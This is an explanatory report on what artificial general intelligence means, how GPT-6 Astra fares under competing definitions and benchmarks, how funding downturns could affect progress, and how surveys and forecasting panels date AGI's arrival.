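# Artificial general intelligence as a research goal: why timelines disagree and what a funding downturn would change

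## What artificial general intelligence means and how the pursuit of it is paid for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one bounded job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Nobody has settled how broad or how good an AGI's abilities must be. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, built its mission statement around AGI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes schemes for measuring progress toward it. Microsoft (2025) announced, after renegotiating its contract with OpenAI, that it could now pursue AGI alone or with partners. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. Pursuing it costs so much that the pace depends on whether investors keep paying.

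The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. It caught on in the 2000s. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI researchers Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel with popularising it. The goal is older than the name. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson was still writing about "human-level artificial intelligence", and his test was whether machines could do the tasks people are paid to do.

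### The main definitions and their tests

Goldfeder and colleagues think AGI is the wrong goal, but their way of sorting its definitions is useful even to readers who disagree. They sort definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Most well-known definitions concern what a system can already do and cover only tasks humans can do.

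OpenAI's definition is the best known. Its charter of April 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", wording that Willison (2026) traces through the company's website in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under this definition, a system must outperform people at most paid work without a person directing each step. The charter does not say which tasks count, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out the same gap. Language models drafted most of the text of this report from the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection,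 that economic value is itself a contentious goal for researchers.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid to use instead of a single threshold. One axis is breadth, either narrow or general, and the other is performance compared with skilled adults. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Below Competent is "Emerging", where the scheme places the systems of about 2024. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, and do not require a body, though *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes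 that they think physical abilities would make a system more general. The same survey records an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think two categories of breadth are too few and propose five.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies Competent as the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. This is a much lower bar than it may sound. A median accountant who is also a median programmer and a median translator would be a remarkable employee, but would not outperform humans at any of the three jobs.

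*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency in them. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, adapts the tests that psychologists give to people, and weights each ability at 10%, so that a score of 100% means AGI. Anyone can administer the tests by hand. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

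| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

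The total doubled in about two years, but the score for long-term memory storage did not change. This measures the ability to learn new things and keep them, which anyone starting a new job needs. Because the weights are equal, a system that could store nothing might still reach 90%, so the total is a poor guide to how useful the system would be. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and acknowledge that the score does not directly predict automation. Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out a taxonomy of human cognition, on the grounds that existing benchmarks neither cover its full breadth nor compare machines robustly with people.

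François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rejects measuring intelligence by performance on known tasks. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at any such task, so a high score is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, uses a similar definition of AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

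Chollet's measure descends from a formula that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, as Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, explains. Legg and Hutter score an agent $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ runs over every computable environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that the agent can expect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore weigh most. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and it depends on which reference computer one picks; Bennett notes that a suitable pick makes any software agent come out as optimal. The formula is of interest to theorists, but it cannot settle whether a product on sale is AGI.

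The ARC tests can be run on actual AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, which consists of turn-based games with no instructions or language. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

For some years AGI also had a financial definition. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. Willison recounts a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that they had agreed AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent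 expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so.

New terms on 27 April 2026 replaced the AGI test with calendar dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

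Forecasters use different targets, and changing the target can shift the median answer by decades. Some date "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Surveys often use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which has had two meanings. Sarma and colleagues quote an older definition, under which machines can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. In the large survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

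### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. The headline of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reports that Brockman personally thinks "we're there" but that OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI. Days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

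On the published results, Astra does not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports the company's figures alongside the charter's wording. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. These results show clear gains in autonomy, but none compares Astra with people doing the same work, as the charter's word "outperform" requires. A model that scores well below 50% on workflows is also hard to describe as doing most paid work by itself, and the charter does not exempt physical work.

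Whether Astra qualifies is less clear under the Google DeepMind levels. To rate it Competent, evaluators would need evidence that it reaches the median of skilled adults on most tasks. OpenAI's launch results are strong in software, mathematics and computer use, but they cover a small part of that range. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues is stricter in one respect, because a system must score full marks in all ten abilities. Their published scores stop at GPT-5. To pass, a newer model would have to score 43 points more than GPT-5, including ten in long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

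Most of the argument has been about ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that shows the game to the model and carries its moves back. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

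OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning Astra does. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, though with reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, oddly higher than at the low setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. This suggests that under the Standard harness Astra had more trouble remembering what it had worked out than working it out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation fits poorly with ARC Prize's account of the ARC-AGI-3 scores, in which the two harnesses differ in what the model gets to remember.

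Astra's "real" score is either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether its memory machinery counts as part of the system. OpenAI had already argued that it should. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of a game with retained reasoning and compaction, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Counting memory seems fair enough, since a person playing the game remembers what she has just tried. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should also manage with the Standard harness, and that comparisons between companies need common conditions. Under common conditions, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and acknowledges that TNW's own launch story had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

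ARC Prize's definition also includes efficiency, which it measures in moves. Its baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it, from a test of about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so that sum would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

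Astra has thus come very close to a perfect score, under one set of conditions, on a test that ARC Prize designed to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. ARC Prize still says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof, so it is not moving the goalposts now. The definition covers *any* skill, which no single set of games could establish, and ARC Prize points out that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

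The old profit threshold would not help Astra either. Benchmarks cannot show that a system can earn $100 billion, and since April 2026 whether it can no longer affects what OpenAI owes Microsoft.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and Chen and colleagues did the same in 2026, both before Astra existed. Goldfeder and colleagues blame both claims on confusion around the term. In reply to Chen and colleagues, they add that language alone is not intelligence and that people can adapt to places they have never seen. They cite a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which asks whether a machine could walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Astra's results weaken part of this reply, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are unfamiliar and use no language, but the results don't show that Astra could pass the kitchen test.

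Aguilera Briones tested a claim of this kind against the main definitions: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under a definition that counts performance on tasks. It failed under the Google DeepMind levels, the ten-ability test and Chollet's definition, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The test is limited because one author did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra has cast the most doubt on the result under Chollet's definition. Still, outperforming adults on "many" tasks is an easy condition to meet, and claims that AGI has arrived depend mostly on the choice of condition.

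After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, announced that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. Marcus offered a ten-point definition and found that Astra met one or two points. He also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, so he has said in advance what would change his mind.

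### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Two forecasters can agree on a definition of AGI and still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when people use it widely in products and daily work, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. They give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, predictions that may both be right.

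With Astra, a forecast about a capability has already come true, but a forecast about its general use has not. OpenAI says the model can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended computer systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. The company has kept the most dangerous of these abilities for a small group of vetted users, according to Business Standard.

Historians of technology have found long gaps between a technology's adoption and its economic effect. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets productivity gains against the number of people trying a free website. Still, adopting software doesn't require rebuilding a factory,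 and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own introduction, so the delay may well be shorter for AI than it was for electricity.

A shortage of money could delay each of these events separately. If a developer cannot pay for training, the capability comes later. If it can train a model but cannot afford the computers to serve millions of users, deployment comes later. Businesses that cut their budgets in a recession might put off reorganising their work around AI, which would delay the economic effect even though the model is available to buy.

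### From investment to capability

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that building ever more powerful AI "requires a lot of capital for computational power", in a passage that Willison quotes. It chose to cover the cost by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", because it thought that building a product, the more obvious option, would change its focus. It has since built a very large product business, which is some indication of how much capital the work turned out to need.

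AI developers raise money by selling shares and borrowing, and companies such as Google and Microsoft can also draw on the profits of their older businesses. A developer, or the cloud company from which it rents computers, spends the money on chips, buildings, electricity and researchers. A company can stop hiring at once, but a data centre takes a long time to plan, build and connect to the grid, so the computers that come into use this year mostly result from spending decisions made in earlier years.

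The developer spends its money mostly on compute, the amount of calculation it can do, and has to divide this among several uses. Training compute produces the next model. Experimental compute lets researchers test ideas, many of which fail, in search of methods that yield a better model from the same amount of calculation. This kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. The developer also needs compute to answer its customers. Chips being used to answer customers are not available for training, and a company that needs cash has a reason to shift compute from research to customers.

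A simple way to combine the two routes to a better model is to multiply them. If $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods, then the effective compute behind a model is

$$E = A \times C$$

Doubling either $A$ or $C$ doubles $E$, and doubling both quadruples it. Funding increases $C$ directly and increases $A$ by paying for experiments and researchers. A funding cut can therefore slow progress by more than the smaller training budget would suggest, though the effect on $A$ may take longer to show. Researchers with less compute might also put more effort into methods that need less of it, which would raise $A$. The formula does not give the size of either effect.

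The developer then has to earn revenue from the better model. Customers pay subscriptions, businesses pay by usage, and the revenue covers the cost of serving them and, if there is enough, part of the next round of chips. Some of the revenue can't be reinvested, such as the share that OpenAI owes Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap. If revenue can't cover the next round, the developer has to go back to investors, using its sales figures as part of its case.

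Investors who put in more than current sales justify are paying for what they think a later model will earn. AGI is the product that promises the largest return, so the dispute over its definition is partly financial. Aguilera Briones observes that OpenAI has kept raising capital on the promise of AGI while its chief executive questions whether the term is useful, and argues that whoever sets the definition can move company valuations.

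### Four kinds of downturn

People who talk about an AI crash may have any of four events in mind, and they would act on research in different ways.

The mildest kind of downturn for research is a fall in share prices, which makes the owners of AI companies poorer on paper but leaves their data centres and chips running. It can still lead to a shortage of funds. New shares raise less money, staff paid partly in shares may leave, and lenders may become nervous. This matters sooner to a company that needs a new round of investment every year than to one that pays for its chips out of profits, which can ignore its share price for a good while.

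Spending on AI may also grow more slowly, or it may fall. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a developer spends 100, 200 and 400 on chips in three successive years, the price of computing stays constant, and no chip wears out. The developer then owns computing worth 700. The table shows its position a year later, depending on how much it spends in the fourth year.

| Fourth-year spending | Change in spending | Computing owned | Growth in computing |
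|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | +100% | 1,500 | +114% |
| 500 | +25% | 1,200 | +71% |
| 300 | −25% | 1,000 | +43% |
| 0 | −100% | 700 | 0% |

A developer that cuts its spending by a quarter still ends the year with 43% more computing than it had, because spending adds to its stock of chips, and that stock shrinks only when old chips go out of use faster than new ones arrive. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a real cut would hurt more than the table implies, although newer chips would soften it by doing more calculation per dollar. Chips also need electricity and people to run them, so a developer that is badly short of cash might own computers it cannot afford to run.

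An AI winter is deeper and longer than an ordinary funding downturn. Funding for AI research shrinks sharply for several years, and interest in the field fades with it. Sarma and colleagues describe a winter by its result, as a dormant period with fewer research advances. That description assumes that research slows, so to study how money affects progress, it is better to define a winter by funding and interest and then look at what happened to the research.

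Sarma and colleagues think another AI winter remains plausible and might be triggered by a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulatory intervention. Only tighter credit starts with the supply of money. In the other cases, the research, its inputs or its public standing would suffer first, and investors would leave afterwards. Funding and progress would then both decline, but the loss of funding would not have caused the slowdown. Their analysis largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue, though at varying rates, and does not explore a winter in detail.

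## Surveys of researchers, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Since at least 2009, researchers have asked AI experts when they expect human-level machines. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one 2023 survey, responses implied 2047 under one wording and 2116 under another, for two milestones that look nearly identical.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers much the same questions four times, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two rounds, which had 738 respondents in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, after AI Impacts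 widened its search from two venues to six.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before GPT-5 or any later model was on sale. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

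The best-known question uses the stricter of the two definitions of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. It also tells them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

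Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, so that $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$. It then averages the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. People often call it the median forecast, though it may differ from the middle respondent's date.

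| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio and the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, probably because of rounding.

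Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by only one year. It then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters on AI safety. Forecasts for particular abilities moved much less. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the average date came forward by one year, and 11 of the dates moved back. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not come forward by as much. Even so, the researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about HLMI than about the steps toward it.

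### Two questions about nearly the same event

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the forecast for full automation was 2116, based on 774 answers, while the forecast for HLMI was 2047, based on 1,714 answers. These dates are inconsistent, because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Machines that can do every task (HLMI) should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

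Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The questionnaire therefore doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' description of full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a requirement that would help to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. This seems a likelier cause than the assumption about disruption, which could produce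 so large a gap only if respondents thought a very long interruption of science quite probable.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it could do 99% of them. On these estimates, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%.

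The form of the question affects forecasts even when the milestone is the same. AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gives the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asks for the probability of HLMI by each. In 2023, the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave it a 50% chance within 34. The 2047 date combines the two groups' answers.

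Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that blending forecasts requires choosing which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. For example, if two respondents have exponential curves (the simplest kind of gamma distribution) that reach 50% after 10 and 100 years, averaging the curves gives a 50% date about 26 years away, while averaging the two dates gives 55 years.

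Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept its wording and methods nearly constant. The 13-year shift was statistically significant when Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who chose the years. The venues added in 2023 do not seem to have caused it, since their authors held opinions similar to those of authors from the original two venues. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that researchers' expectations moved sharply earlier, but much weaker evidence that HLMI will arrive around 2042.

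### A standing panel and an open platform

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

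For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with how well people performed in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post words the definition differently, with "top human performance" as the bar.

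The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Anyone who quotes "2050" without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall probability:

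$$P(\text{AGI by }2050)\approx 0.8\times 0.5=0.4$$

The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, between 2050 and 2065. This is only a guide, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.

The panel's definition is demanding, but HLMI is more so because it covers physical work, does not exempt a tenth of the tasks, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. If the two groups thought alike, the panel's date should be earlier, but it is eight years later than the AI Impacts date of 2042, even though the panel answered more than a year afterwards and had seen far better models. The panel's question also required a commercial product and agreement among the panelists, which might account for a few of the years. The rest of the gap presumably reflects who answered and how each organisation combined the answers.

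The institute has previously misreported a forecast of how many panelists would agree. Its report presented the forecast as an ordinary probability, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, records the correction. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge, in 2030, that events most resemble a "rapid" scenario. This is a prediction about future opinion, so a panelist could give it while thinking the future majority will be wrong.

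Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter and update forecasts, give much earlier dates. As of July 2026, the community's date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Both questions depend on whether a system meets a set of capability thresholds. These are easier to satisfy than the panel's definition, because a system can pass a list of tests and still be unable to do many jobs.

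Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on criteria of this kind have fallen from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria include a test of robotics. The thresholds did not change over that time. Estimates in the AI Impacts surveys moved much less. It's hard to say how much of the difference between Metaculus and the panel comes from the easier criteria, because Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers at any time, and people who volunteer to forecast AGI may be more excited about it than the average researcher.

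An easier definition also helps to explain the short timelines in poll results from October 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, gives the results. AGI here meant a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, so about two-thirds thought it was here or at most five years away. Yet 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both opinions. The two are compatible, since a breakthrough can come quickly. With only 103 respondents, the poll is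 better for showing how a looser definition changes the answers than for estimating a date.

Some prominent forecasters have moved further since the panel closed in May. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several statements from the autumn. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control, wrote that it now seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He means a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

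The most influential new evidence behind these statements is a report of 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models themselves were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. As Mother Jones points out, the people giving the warnings belong to a small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Even in that circle, most expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

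### Who answers

Surveys can give very different dates depending on who responds. The best-known early survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, had 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of them came from a conference on AGI and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The AGI group also had the highest response rate. People who have chosen to work on general intelligence presumably think it is more achievable than do people who build software for specific tasks, such as reading mammograms.

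Gruetzemacher and colleagues could test this directly, because one of their three conferences was devoted to human-level AI. The conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast in the survey. Attendees of the human-level AI conference expected faster progress and were more confident of it.

AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting authors from general AI venues, but leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks these companies' staff are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey. These employees see unreleased models and would know first if progress were speeding up or stalling. They also tend to have a financial stake in the outcome, so including more of them would add information and bias.

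For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, at several universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth. If researchers at large are divided in the same way, a survey with too few company staff will give later dates than the whole field would, though 25 interviews are too few to establish how much later.

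Low response rates could also bias the results. About 21% of the researchers AI Impacts approached in 2016 replied, and about 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Such a check can detect imbalances in observable characteristics, but not in opinions about AGI, which are unknown for people who did not reply. The mix of respondents' backgrounds also matters, because in 2016, 2022 and 2023 those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

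### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, except those whose dates have passed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected old predictions of human-level AI, argued that forecasters tend to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they are writing. If so, the dates would mostly reflect that habit. But Armstrong and Sotala had few predictions to work from, and the AI Impacts surveys do not fit the pattern. The distance to HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, far more than the eight years that passed. The last two surveys do fall within the 15-to-25-year range, as does the panel's 2050. If the distance is still about 20 years in 2035, Armstrong and Sotala's argument will look right.

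Short-range forecasts can be checked against results, and most have predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with results. Todd sits on the LEAP panel and includes his own errors. The table combines his comparisons with one from the Forecasting Research Institute. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate.

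| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
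| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecast became outdated while the survey was still open. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the institute began the survey. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, and that model had already made most of the gain that the median expert expected by December.

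The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd notes that in the December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and doing so may take years. If the solution holds up, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late on a question within their own field. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

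Todd attributes his early errors partly to averaging two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score grows at a steady proportional rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

Company leaders did best in his comparison, though they were a little too optimistic. He suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. The executives' record doesn't show that their AGI dates are right as well. They had inside knowledge of the products they were forecasting, which their own companies were already developing, and they need investors to believe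 in what comes later.

The record is also better in one respect than the table implies. Panels have underestimated what AI systems can do on tests, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The panel's definition of AGI lies somewhere between test performance and economic impact, since it requires a system to beat professionals at real work but not to replace them. The underestimates of test performance are a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. They don't show what the right date is, because the slowest ability to arrive may be one that no current benchmark measures.

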